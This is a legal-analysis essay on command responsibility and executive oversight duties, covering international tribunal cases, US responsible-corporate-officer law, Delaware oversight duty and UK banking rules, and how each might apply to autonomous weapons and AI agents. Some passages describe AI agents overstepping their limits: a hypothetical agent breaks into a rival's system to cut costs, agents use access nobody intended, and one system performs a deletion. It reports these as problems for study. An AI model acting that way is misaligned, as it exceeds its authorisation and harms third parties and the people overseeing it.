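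The best-known modern example is Alfred Musema, director of the Gisovu Tea Factory in western Rwanda. During the 1994 genocide, factory employees joined attacks on Tutsi refugees in the nearby hills, some traveling in factory vehicles. In January 2000 the Rwanda tribunal convicted Musema of genocide and extermination and sentenced him to life in prison. It held him responsible both for his own part in the attacks and as the superior of employees who took part.

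Musema had no military rank. The judges found that he had legal and financial control over his employees, chiefly because he could appoint and remove them. He could therefore have dismissed, or threatened to dismiss, employees who committed crimes. The judges were not satisfied that he had the same control over other people in the area, including villagers who grew tea for the factory, even if those people respected or feared him.

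Musema's case does not settle how much a manager must find out, because he took part in several of the attacks himself. A director who stayed in the office and heard rumors would have raised a much harder question. The ICTY also said that the doctrine covers civilians only if their control over subordinates is similar in degree to a military commander's. The power to dismiss someone is weaker than the power to arrest or court-martial them, and few employers have as much authority as a camp commander.

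### Two standards in the Rome Statute

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, sets different mental elements for military commanders and other superiors. A military commander, or someone effectively acting as one, is liable if he knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". Any other superior must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, and the crimes must concern activities within that superior's effective responsibility and control.

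Vuletić explains in *Rethinking Command Responsibility in the Context of Emerging AI Weapons* that the standard for military commanders includes unconscious negligence, in which the commander never thought about the risk. A civilian superior is responsible only if they were aware of the circumstances and willfully disregarded their duties.

The table compares these rules with the ICTY's. It assumes that the superior had effective control and did nothing about the crimes.

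| Situation | ICTY | Article 28: military commander | Article 28: other superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of the crimes reached the superior's office, but the superior never read it | Liable, because the information was available | Probably liable, because a commander should read such reports | Liable only if the superior consciously ignored a clear warning |
| The superior never set up a reporting system, and no warning arrived | Not liable for that failure alone | Liable if the circumstances should have led the commander to find out | Not liable |

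The usual justification for the stricter military rule is that commanders direct people whose job is to use deadly force and can restrain them through a disciplinary system. This is a good reason to expect more of a general than of a tea factory's director. It is a weaker reason to expect more of a general than of a civilian who runs an armed police force or a private security company, although the stricter rule also applies to such a civilian if a court finds that they were effectively acting as a military commander.

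### Bemba and the remote commander

A superior who knows about crimes is not guilty if he took necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Naser Orić* (2008) defines "necessary" measures as those that show a genuine attempt to prevent or punish, and "reasonable" measures as those within the superior's material powers. A superior who cannot punish anyone may satisfy the duty by reporting the crime to the authorities. A crisis does not remove the duty. The Case Matrix Network quotes a 2011 appeal judgment in which the Rwanda tribunal rejected Colonel Théoneste Bagosora's argument that it did.

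The ICC applied this test to Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese rebel movement. In October 2002, he sent troops into the neighboring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. Over the following months they murdered, raped and robbed civilians. Bemba spent most of that time at his headquarters in Congo. In March 2016 the trial judges convicted him, as a military commander, of murder, rape and pillage, and in June they sentenced him to 18 years in prison. It was the ICC's first conviction based on command responsibility.

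Bemba had warned his troops in a speech, set up an inquiry and had a few soldiers tried for looting. The trial judges found these steps grossly inadequate and thought he had taken them mainly to protect his movement's reputation. They listed other things he could have done, including withdrawing the troops.

On June 8, 2018, the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that a court may not simply compare what he did with a list of what he might have done. It criticized the trial judges for giving too much weight to Bemba's motives and for not properly considering the difficulties he faced as a remote commander, with troops in a foreign country where he had limited power to investigate. Separately, it held that many of the individual crimes in the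 conviction fell outside the charges.

The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They argued that the majority should have deferred to the trial judges' findings of fact.

The decision makes distance one of the facts that determine which measures were reasonable, but it does not exempt remote commanders from responsibility. Bemba, however, created the distance himself by sending troops abroad while he stayed at home. If a court expects less of a commander because he is far away, it should presumably also expect him to arrange more beforehand, such as sending independent investigators with the troops. The majority's reasoning about investigations also does little to answer the trial judges' point about withdrawal, which Bemba could order from anywhere.

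### A crime by a subordinate

In all these cases, somebody under the accused's command had clearly committed a crime. The appeal of Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander in besieged Srebrenica, shows what happens when a court does not establish this.

In late 1992 and early 1993, Serb prisoners at a police station and another building in Srebrenica were severely abused, and several were beaten to death. The trial judges found that the military police were responsible for the prisoners and that Orić had effective control over the military police from November 27, 1992. They sentenced him to two years in prison for failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment.

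But the people who beat the prisoners were guards and outsiders the guards let in. The trial judges did not find that any of them belonged to the military police or was Orić's subordinate. The only subordinate they linked to the crimes was Atif Krdžić, the commander of the military police, whom they called "responsible" without explaining what crime he had committed.

The appeals judges accepted that this indirect link could have been enough in principle. A superior can have effective control through intermediate officers, and he can be liable when a subordinate helps someone else commit a crime. Krdžić would have been guilty of aiding and abetting if he had knowingly left the prisoners unprotected and this had substantially contributed to the killings. But the trial judges had found only that Krdžić's "conspicuous absence" coincided with more killings, not that it had a substantial effect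 on the crimes or that he knew it would assist them.

The ICTY overturned the conviction on appeal in July 2008, because the trial judges had not found that any subordinate of Orić was criminally responsible. They had also considered only whether Orić knew about the *crimes*, not whether he knew about Krdžić's *criminal conduct*. Prosecutors argued that in a locked prison these were "one and the same", since nobody can beat a prisoner without help from whoever holds the key. The appeal judges replied that prisoners might have attacked one another, or that the guards might merely have been negligent. When asked for evidence of Krdžić's responsibility and Orić's knowledge of it, the prosecutors could not point to any, so the judges acquitted Orić instead of ordering a retrial.

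The judges had no doubt that grave crimes had taken place. Their point about negligent guards means that a subordinate's carelessness does not by itself make a superior criminally liable, however terrible its results. The subordinate must have committed a crime, including whatever mental element that crime requires. Prosecutors do not always need to name the subordinate, but they must show that a subordinate was guilty.

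### Crimes before the commander took charge

A prosecution can also fail because of when the crime took place. Amir Kubura, a staff officer in a Bosnian army brigade, became its acting commander in April 1993. Prosecutors charged him with failing to punish crimes that its soldiers had committed in January, before he took command. In the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Hadzihasanovic et al* (2003), decided before the trial, the appeals judges ruled by three to two that he could not be liable for those crimes, even if he learned of them after becoming commander.

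The majority found no rule of customary international law imposing this liability when the soldiers acted. The 1977 protocol refers to a subordinate who "was committing or was going to commit" a breach, which suggests that the superior must already be in charge at the time. Because nobody may be convicted under a rule that did not exist when they acted, the judges would not extend the liability.

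The result is awkward because if soldiers massacre a village on Monday and their commander is replaced on Tuesday, the old commander may have had no time to punish them and the new one has no duty under this doctrine to do so. The decision also seems to conflict with the idea behind the doctrine. According to IRMCT's *Responsible command as basis for superior responsibility*, the same decision called command responsibility the best way for international criminal law to enforce responsible command, but a new commander who ignores a massacre his men have just committed does not seem to be commanding responsibly.

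The issue came up again in Orić's appeal, because guards had abused prisoners and killed one of them before Orić gained control of the military police. By then, three of the five judges thought the 2003 ruling was wrong. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who had dissented in 2003, called this "a new majority of appellate thought". But he did not join the other two to overturn the ruling, so it remained in force at the tribunal.

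### Guilt for the crime or for neglect

Judges and scholars disagree about what a superior is guilty of. On one view, the superior shares responsibility for the subordinate's crime, so a general who fails to stop a murder is liable for murder. On the other, the general is guilty of neglecting a duty to supervise, and the murder only shows how serious the neglect was.

The wording of Article 28 supports holding superiors responsible for the crime itself, since it makes them "criminally responsible for crimes" that their forces commit. According to a leading commentary cited by Spadaro, most scholars and judges take this view. The view also explains why courts convict superiors of murder or rape rather than of a separate offense of failing to supervise.

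The ICTY's judges were less consistent. In the Čelebići appeal, they wrote that a commander would be tried for his failure to act. In a 2003 appeal about the prison warden Milorad Krnojelac, they wrote that an accused superior is charged with failing in his duty to control his subordinates, not with their crimes. The ICC's trial judges in *Bemba* avoided the choice by describing superior responsibility as its own form of liability.

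Neglect of duty better explains a superior's liability when he only failed to punish. A commander who first hears of a massacre a week later cannot have contributed to it, and it seems wrong to call him a murderer for letting the killers go. If he knew of the plan and could have stopped it, his failure to act helped the killers, and holding him responsible for the murders is easier to defend. Such responsibility is hardest to defend under the "should have known" standard, because a court could convict a careless general of a crime that his soldiers would be guilty of only if they acted deliberately.

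Courts seem to punish a commander's failure to prevent crimes less severely than the crimes themselves. Orić's trial judges gave him two years for failing to prevent murders, far less than a murderer would normally receive. Vuletić reports that German and Croatian statutes treat the negligent form of command responsibility as a separate and less serious offense.

Whichever view a court adopts, command responsibility requires an underlying crime by subordinates. If a general never supervises any soldiers but they commit no crimes, the general has committed at most a disciplinary offense.

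## Whether an AI system can be a subordinate

Command responsibility looks like a promising way to close the blame gap in Case B, because a superior can be guilty of a crime that he neither ordered nor wanted. Several scholars have proposed extending it to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. On this view, a general who is responsible for soldiers acting on their own initiative could also be responsible for a machine that does so. Courts have not tested the idea. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that prosecutors had not yet brought a war crimes case over any AI-enabled targeting system.

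### Why a weapon may not qualify

Spadaro argues that the doctrine cannot apply to a weapon, however autonomous. The argument has four premises.

The superior–subordinate relationship holds only between persons. The 1977 protocol refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control. Several of the signs of effective control that the ICC's judges listed also apply only to human beings, such as the power to promote or discipline someone, or whether the commander represents an ideology that the troops share. Other signs do apply to a machine, since a commander can withdraw it or limit it to a certain area. Spadaro replies that commanders make these decisions about every weapon, including ordinary missiles, which nobody considers subordinates.

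Controlling a tool also differs in kind from controlling people. A commander influences soldiers through the threat of punishment and through training, which assumes common sense and a basic morality, and neither method works on a weapon. A commander can also delegate authority to a lieutenant, who then bears responsibility for using it, but a machine cannot take on responsibility. The contrast is less sharp for today's AI agents, which follow instructions in ordinary language and sometimes refuse them. But they still owe no legal duties, and the same objection applies to treating them as employees in tort law.

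A superior must be able to punish subordinates or report them to someone who can. A military court cannot try software, and Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivating it serves any purpose of punishment. Spadaro takes effective control to mean the ability to carry out a superior's duties, and concludes that no one has it over a weapon. This definition is probably the weakest premise, because the tribunals defined effective control as the ability to prevent *or* punish crimes, and a commander who can switch a weapon off can prevent much of the harm it might do.

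The last premise is that a subordinate must have committed a crime, including its mental element. Attacking civilians is a war crime under the Rome Statute only if the attack is intentional. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier and kills the passengers, on Spadaro's view it cannot have intended anything, so it has committed no crime for which its commander could be held responsible.

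### Is the criminal act enough?

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) give the fullest reply in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, which Spadaro discusses at length. They start from the organization around the commander, including its procedures, equipment, training and legal authority. This organization sets limits on the choices that both soldiers and autonomous weapons make. The main difference is that a commander controls soldiers through personal and institutional means and weapons through technical ones.

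Whether the commander has effective control depends on the weapon and how the commander uses it. A commander who can watch a weapon in real time and abort its mission probably has control. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, is a harder case. The facility's network was not connected to the internet, so the operators could not communicate with the worm after releasing it. Buchan and Tsagourias also accept that a commander lacks effective control over a "rogue" weapon, one that pursues a goal outside the framework of command. They distinguish this from a weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way because it processes information differently.

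To address punishment, they rely on the Rome Statute's requirement that commanders "repress" crimes. The ICC's trial judges in *Bemba* read this word to include restraining and holding back. A commander could therefore repress a weapon's crimes by having a defect patched or taking the weapon out of the field.

Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether a weapon might have a guilty mind, since it can register a target and the expected result of attacking it. They prefer the view that the criminal act is enough to establish the underlying crime. A weapon that attacks a civilian network has done something the law prohibits, and who is culpable is a separate question.

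Their best example is a soldier who kills civilians while suffering from a mental impairment. The soldier has an excuse and cannot be convicted, but a commander who could have stopped the killing and did not is still responsible. They contrast this with a soldier who kills in self-defense. That killing is justified, so the commander had no crime to prevent.

Spadaro answers that an excuse is exceptional. The law treats soldiers as capable of guilt and makes allowances for the few who are not, whereas a machine can never form the required mental element. We would add that an excused soldier may still have that mental element. A deluded soldier, for example, may fully intend to kill the people in front of him. His case shows that a commander can be liable when the subordinate is not to blame, but not that one can be liable when nobody intended the killing.

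The case law also supports Spadaro's view. For their definition of a crime, Buchan and Tsagourias cite a passage in Naser Orić's trial judgment that refers to the prosecutors' brief. Orić was acquitted on appeal for lack of a guilty subordinate, which weighs against their definition. Prosecutors do not have to identify the individual perpetrators, as Buchan and Tsagourias point out, but a court can be sure that unidentified soldiers who massacred a village did so deliberately.

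### Digital subordinates

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) extends the doctrine to systems that only recommend targets. Its main examples are Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Gospel identifies structures to attack, and Lavender scores individuals by their similarity to known militants. The paper cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Lavender at first flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential militants. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was male, although the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

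Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" that a commander must supervise in the same ways as soldiers. Training would mean designing the system to distinguish civilians from combatants, testing it in controlled conditions and correcting its errors. Monitoring would mean watching it in real time and being able to override or stop it. The commander would also have to question its recommendations instead of relying on them.

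Scharf and Bazzy accept that an AI system has no agency or intent, which makes it difficult to discipline. Investigators would reconstruct its decisions from recorded data, but any punishment would fall on the people responsible for the system. On their account, the AI is therefore a subordinate for training and monitoring but not for discipline. This is reasonable as a list of good practices, but it does not explain whose crime the commander failed to prevent.

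Scharf and Bazzy's proposal would also greatly widen the class of commanders to include developers, procurement officers and operators, because each has some authority over how the system behaves. A developer who trains a targeting model on biased images may have more influence over who dies than any officer in the field. But the ICTY held in the Čelebići case that even substantial influence is not effective control. A procurement officer who bought a system usually has no power to stop a strike that uses it.

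Buchan and Tsagourias are otherwise sympathetic to the extension, but they define commanders much more narrowly. They would exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorize a weapon for military use. They would count a programmer as a commander only in exceptional circumstances, when he effectively shares control of an operation with the officer in charge. Their reading of the doctrine seems better. The developer with the biased images may deserve punishment for their own conduct, but not for failing to restrain a subordinate.

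### The operator's state of mind

People approved Lavender's recommendations. A prosecutor could try to avoid the question of whether an AI system can be a subordinate by treating the officer who approved the strike as the subordinate, since the officer is a person who can commit crimes and be punished.

The obstacle is Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. An accused who did not aim at the harm must have been virtually certain that it would follow. Foreseeing possible harm and accepting the risk is not enough. Zamani notes in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that the ICC confirmed this strict reading in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

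Suppose an officer approves a target from a list that is wrong one time in ten. The officer probably believes the target is a militant but knows he may not be, which is recklessness at most. An officer who approves a thousand such targets can be almost certain that some are civilians, but it is unclear whether this would prove intent in any particular strike.

An operator's lack of intent also protects the operator's superior. Article 28 of the Rome Statute allows courts to convict a military commander who only "should have known" of a crime, but the operator must still have committed that crime, which requires intent. An army could therefore reduce its commanders' liability by relying on systems that its operators do not understand.

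Spadaro identifies a limit to this protection. The first time a weapon malfunctions and kills civilians, its operator may not have known that it could, in which case neither the operator nor the superior is guilty. After that, both are on notice. If the operator keeps using a weapon that he now knows will hit civilians, he may have the required mental element, and a commander who lets him do so is responsible in the ordinary way. The commander might have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed. Some rules also require a lower level of fault than Article 30. The 1977 protocol prohibits "wilful" attacks on civilians, and the Red Cross commentary interprets that word to include recklessness.

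Scharf and Bazzy suggest avoiding the problem by convicting people as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the same Katanga case. The ICC convicted Katanga as an accessory for knowingly contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro, for example by supplying weapons, although the judges did not find that he had carried out the crimes himself. But the fighters he helped committed deliberate crimes, whereas a person who contributes to a targeting system's mistake has helped with something that, on Scharf and Bazzy's own account, nobody intended.

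### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller argued in a 2023 article that critics of autonomous weapons overstate this gap. A soldier commits no war crime if he attacks a civilian vehicle that he honestly believes is an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. In Heller's view, a gap created by autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because the machines should misidentify targets less often.

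In a 2025 reply, Bo accepts that the law already leaves many civilian deaths unpunished but denies that this is inevitable. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine error rates. States have not agreed what error rate is acceptable, and there are no good statistics on human targeting errors. A system's accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, because people label the training data and choose what counts as suspicious behavior, while the system's output influences what the officer believes. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process.

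Heller is right to compare machines with people, and the comparison largely resolves cases of honest misidentification. It does not resolve cases involving acts that a person could hardly commit by mistake, such as the bombing of surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example or the break-in in Case B. Bo's reply is most persuasive about the people who set up the process. If a commander allows 20 seconds to check each target, it is hard to treat the resulting deaths as only an operator's honest mistake.

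### A new offense of neglect

Bo expects criminal law to shift toward omissions, because the human's remaining task is to supervise, and toward mental elements based on risk. Buchan and Tsagourias think command responsibility already works this way. They side with those who see it as neglect of duty, and quote ICTY trial judges who wrote that a commander is not responsible "as though he had committed the crime himself". If the wrong is the commander's neglect, the soldier's or machine's state of mind seems to matter less.

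But that view still requires a crime by a subordinate. Removing that requirement would create a new offense of carelessly failing to control a dangerous system, which is close to what Yamashita's prosecutors argued for. It may well be a good offense to have.

Judges who simply adapted the doctrine, as Scharf and Bazzy hope, would risk convicting people retroactively. The adapted doctrine would also make a commander who negligently deployed a faulty weapon guilty of a war crime that direct perpetrators can commit only intentionally. Spadaro objects that this would punish anyone in supposed control of a weapon for negligence and would widen the mismatch between what superiors do and what courts convict them of.

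A separate offense with a lower penalty, on the German and Croatian model, would avoid most of this, but states would find it hard to agree on one internationally. Scharf and Bazzy, who reject strict criminal liability partly because it would need a new treaty, report that experts fear reopening the existing treaties would give states a chance to weaken them. National legislatures could create the offense without reopening those treaties.

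### Can people supervise these systems?

Punishing a supervisor for neglect is fair only if the supervisor could have done better. Oimann and Salatino (2025) review psychological experiments relevant to command responsibility. The experiments concern commanders' sense of responsibility and how others judge them, so they do not show whether a human supervisor would notice an AI system's errors.

In a 2018 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the commander told the agent to give the victim painful shocks. Participants reported how responsible they felt. They also estimated the time between an action and its result, an indirect measure of their sense of agency, because people tend to perceive that interval as shorter when they feel they caused the result. Both commanders and agents had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose and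 acted for themselves. In a 2021 study, people who freely chose which order to give showed less brain activity linked to empathy than people who freely chose and then delivered the shock themselves.

Commanders in the 2021 study rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than when they gave them to a human.

Kneer and Christen presented people in Japan, Germany and the United States with a version of Sparrow's case. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether he had sent a human pilot or an autonomous aircraft, while Germans and Americans blamed him more for sending the aircraft. But participants blamed the commander who sent the autonomous aircraft less than they blamed a human pilot who committed the crime himself, and many were willing to blame the machine. So some of the blame that a human pilot would have received did not fall on any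 person.

Oimann and Salatino do not conclude that commanders should escape responsibility, since feeling less responsible is no defense. They warn that treating the machine as a subordinate could encourage "strategic moral scapegoating", in which superiors delegate to machines because they expect some of the blame to fall on the machines.

Accounts of how people use these systems provide more direct evidence on supervision. The 20-second checks on Lavender's targets suggest that approval had become a formality. Scharf and Bazzy attribute such behavior partly to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, which designers can make worse by how they present a recommendation. Speed also makes supervision difficult, as it did in the PocketOS deletion. Buchan and Tsagourias note that a cyber weapon may attack within nanoseconds of reporting its target.

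A nominal supervisor may then take the blame. Bo cites Madeleine Clare Elish's research on aviation accidents. As automated systems took over more of the flying, responsibility stayed focused on the pilot, and the nearest human operators took the blame for the shortcomings of technology that others had promoted as foolproof. Bo sees the same tendency in some cases involving autonomous vehicles.

The requirement of effective control offers some protection against this. An analyst with 20 seconds and no access to the underlying intelligence has little material ability to prevent a wrongful strike, whatever the analyst's title. The officer who set the 20-second limit and could have changed it has much more. Buchan and Tsagourias consider commanders who plead that they could not have predicted what a highly autonomous weapon would do. They argue that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon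 he has not tested, or send one where he cannot control it or reliably predict its behavior.

### What a civilian deployer can take from this

The international doctrine covers only international crimes such as genocide and war crimes, so it does not apply to the freight broker. But we can ask what would happen in Case B if a legislature extended the same rules to ordinary crimes.

In Spadaro's view, the subordinate is the employee who runs the AI agent, not the agent itself. That employee wanted cheaper freight and knew nothing of the break-in, so the manager had no crime by a subordinate to prevent. In Buchan and Tsagourias's view, the unauthorized entry alone might be enough to make the manager responsible, if the manager had effective control. The break-in was probably an unexpected way of carrying out the order to cut costs, not the act of a rogue agent. Even so, a manager who never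 opened the agent's logs would escape liability under Article 28's test for civilian superiors.

The superior's preventive duties are more useful. Spadaro thinks a military superior should train operators to understand how a system works, how it may fail and how to switch it off. The superior should also limit where and when they use it, obtain reports on what it did, and suspend it after a serious error. A brokerage could do all of this, which would help it defend against a negligence claim. The reports would also affect what its managers know.

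Suppose a report shows that the agent entered the rival's system, and the manager lets the same employee run it again with the same access because it saved money. If the employee has also read the report and expects another break-in, a prosecutor may now be able to show that a human subordinate knowingly committed a crime and that the manager knowingly allowed it. That would satisfy even Spadaro's version of the doctrine, though nobody would be guilty of the first break-in.

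## Executives who fail to prevent harm

In Case B the broker's manager does not bear command responsibility because no subordinate committed a crime. Under some domestic rules, an executive is liable if the company broke the law and the executive could have stopped it. These rules are exceptions. In the United States, officers and directors are normally not personally liable for their company's violations unless they were directly involved (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, *Corporate Governance 2026*, 2026).

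### Responsible corporate officers

The main exception in American criminal law began with a case against Buffalo Pharmacal, a drug wholesaler, and its president, Dotterweich. The company bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label, and some were adulterated or mislabeled. Shipping such drugs was a federal misdemeanor even if the shipper did not know of the defect. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although there was no evidence that he had known of the shipments.

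In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. It held that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction was guilty, but declined to list which employees that included. The majority admitted that the rule could be hard on people who had done nothing consciously wrong. It reasoned that Congress had preferred to put that hardship on people who could at least inform themselves rather than on consumers, who could not.

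The modern test comes from the prosecution of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse, and in late 1971 inspectors found the same problem in Baltimore. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

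The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to prove that the violation occurred, that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew of the violation or took part in it. If an officer offers some evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct a violation, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power.

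An executive who delegates a task may still have the power to prevent harm. The Court accepted that a president might be unable to control daily conditions in 874 shops, but thought he could deal with basic sanitation in 16 warehouses. The 1970 letter also weakened Park's defense, because largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and he had reason to know that the arrangement did not work.

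The penalties became more serious in the case of Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. Jack DeCoster owned it, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010, by one official estimate, about 56,000 Americans caught salmonella from contaminated eggs. Investigators traced the outbreak to Quality Egg, where they found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters. Prosecutors agreed that they had identified nobody at the company who knew it was selling contaminated eggs. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

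In *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the DeCosters' prison sentences by two votes to one. The DeCosters argued that the Constitution did not allow prison for other people's acts. The judge who wrote the lead opinion reasoned that an officer is liable for his own failure to prevent the violation, so the liability is not vicarious. The second judge thought *Park* required negligence, and agreed only because the DeCosters had been negligent. The third would not have allowed prison without a guilty mind.

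The responsible corporate officer doctrine does not require a guilty subordinate, whereas Naser Orić was acquitted because the trial judges had not found one. Someone must still have broken the law, but food can be adulterated without anybody intending it. A court could therefore apply the doctrine to harm done by software without deciding whether software can be a subordinate. Suppose a grocery chain tells an AI agent to cut warehouse costs, and the agent cancels the pest control contract. If rats get into the food, the officer in charge of the warehouses is in much the same position as Park, just as if a clerk had canceled the contract.

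Courts developed the doctrine for public welfare offenses, which protect health and safety and often require no proof of a guilty mind, and this limits its reach. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act also expressly cover responsible corporate officers. According to the lead opinion in the DeCosters' case, a crime without *mens rea* was constitutional because the penalty was relatively small, the conviction did not gravely damage their reputations and Congress had intended the rule. Few serious crimes would meet those conditions.

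### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a civil duty of oversight. It began with a lawsuit that shareholders of Caremark, a health care company, brought on the company's behalf against its directors after employees allegedly broke federal and state law. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting legal problems to them. It also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

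Shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a rare success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015 listeria in the company's products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to the complaint, managers had been receiving positive listeria tests since 2013, but the board did not discuss the problem until after the first recall. The board had no committee on food safety and no rule that managers must report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because a board must at least try to monitor a risk that is "mission critical" to its business.

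The test is whether the board tried to prevent the harm. The same opinion contrasts Blue Bell with a bank that paid $50 million in fines after its employees failed to comply with a bank secrecy law. The bank's directors won because they had put a compliance program in place, even though it failed.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, a suit against the company's head of human resources over a culture of sexual harassment. Officers must address warning signs within their own area or report them upward. They are liable only if they acted in bad faith, either by consciously failing to try to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring the signs. McDermott Will & Emery's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* notes that a chief executive's duty covers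 the whole company.

The suit failed a few weeks later. A company's board normally decides whether to bring the company's claims, and the shareholders had not asked the board to sue. They argued that the directors could not judge the matter fairly because they faced liability themselves. But the court had by then dismissed the claims against the directors, so it also dismissed the claim against the officer in its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023).

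Directors and officers owe this duty to the company because they manage its business for the benefit of its shareholders. The plaintiff in *Marchand* was a shareholder who complained that the crisis had forced Blue Bell to accept new investment that diluted existing shares. Any damages the directors paid in his suit would go to Blue Bell. The families of the people who died would need a different claim, such as product liability.

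An oversight claim depends on what the executive did about a risk to the company, so it does not require a crime by an employee, and the risk can come from software. Delaware law may even be less forgiving when the risk comes from AI agents. Executives may assume that their employees are honest unless they have grounds for suspicion, but it is hard to see why that assumption should extend to AI agents, given their record of using access nobody meant them to have. An executive who put agents in charge of bookings and set up no way to learn what they did would have trouble justifying that decision.

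Delaware's standard remains very demanding for plaintiffs. Justice Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, suggested that a careless president might properly answer to the company and its shareholders, but that a criminal conviction needed clearer authority from Congress. American law is now nearly the reverse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park knew about the conditions in Baltimore, while a shareholder suing him for poor oversight in Delaware would have to prove bad faith, which is harder to prove than criminal negligence.

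### Senior managers in British banks

The UK Parliament created the senior managers regime because so few senior bankers were penalized after the 2008 financial crisis. The regime began in 2016 and requires banks to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. When a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, regulators can penalize the manager responsible for that part of the business if they show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament first put the burden of proof on managers, but moved it to the regulators in 2016. The regime now covers most other financial firms.

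The regulators need to show that the firm committed a violation, but not that any employee was guilty of wrongdoing. This existing rule probably fits an agent's supervisor best, because the firm has to decide in advance who is responsible, and the standard is ordinary reasonable care. It already applies to failures of technology. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 under a related conduct rule, finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised its supplier. A manager who relies on an AI developer's assurances could face the same criticism.

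### Proposals for AI oversight

Most recent writing applies these duties to AI without changing them. Petrin's *Corporate Accountability for AI* (2026) describes how a company's liability for harm to outsiders can lead to claims that its directors and officers breached their duties, because the company has suffered a loss. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses an AI tool to draft its chief executive's answers to investors. Nobody checks the answers thoroughly, and one misdescribes the company's compliance with disclosure rules. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) warns that poor governance of AI also exposes companies to securities lawsuits and federal enforcement.

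*Directors 'should be liable' for AI boardroom use* (Hinks, 2026) reports a more ambitious proposal from two Italian professors. Courts generally protect directors from liability for honest business decisions. The professors would hold liable any director who cannot show that they understood and documented the role AI played in a decision. The proposal concerns AI that advises a board, not agents that act for a company. Applied to agents, it would require an executive who gave an agent access to payments to show a record of what the agent could do and who had approved it. That would help with the proof gap, since executives can keep such records much more easily than victims can.

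### Is personal punishment fair?

The usual objection is that these rules punish people for events they could not control. The Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian think tank, argued in a brief in the DeCosters' case that if the courts allowed prison under the doctrine, every executive could reasonably fear prison for acts beyond their control. The objection is stronger for AI agents, because nobody can predict everything they will do. Juries may also judge with hindsight. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards.

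The defense of powerlessness protects an officer who had no authority over the agent, but it works badly for one who chose to use it. That officer could always have prevented the violation by not using an agent. If courts counted this as the power to prevent a violation, the defense would always fail for such officers, and they would be criminally liable for an agent's violations merely because they chose to use it. The negligence reading of *Park* avoids this result, because an officer who limited the agent's access, tested it and responded to warnings would be innocent, however strangely the agent behaved. Courts have not settled whether that reading is correct.

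Critics also worry that executives will avoid useful technology. If a chief executive risks prison for an agent's violation but not for a clerk's, she may keep the clerk, even if the clerk makes more mistakes. However, the responsible corporate officer doctrine makes the officer liable whether a clerk or an agent caused the violation. A statute written only for AI could create this imbalance.

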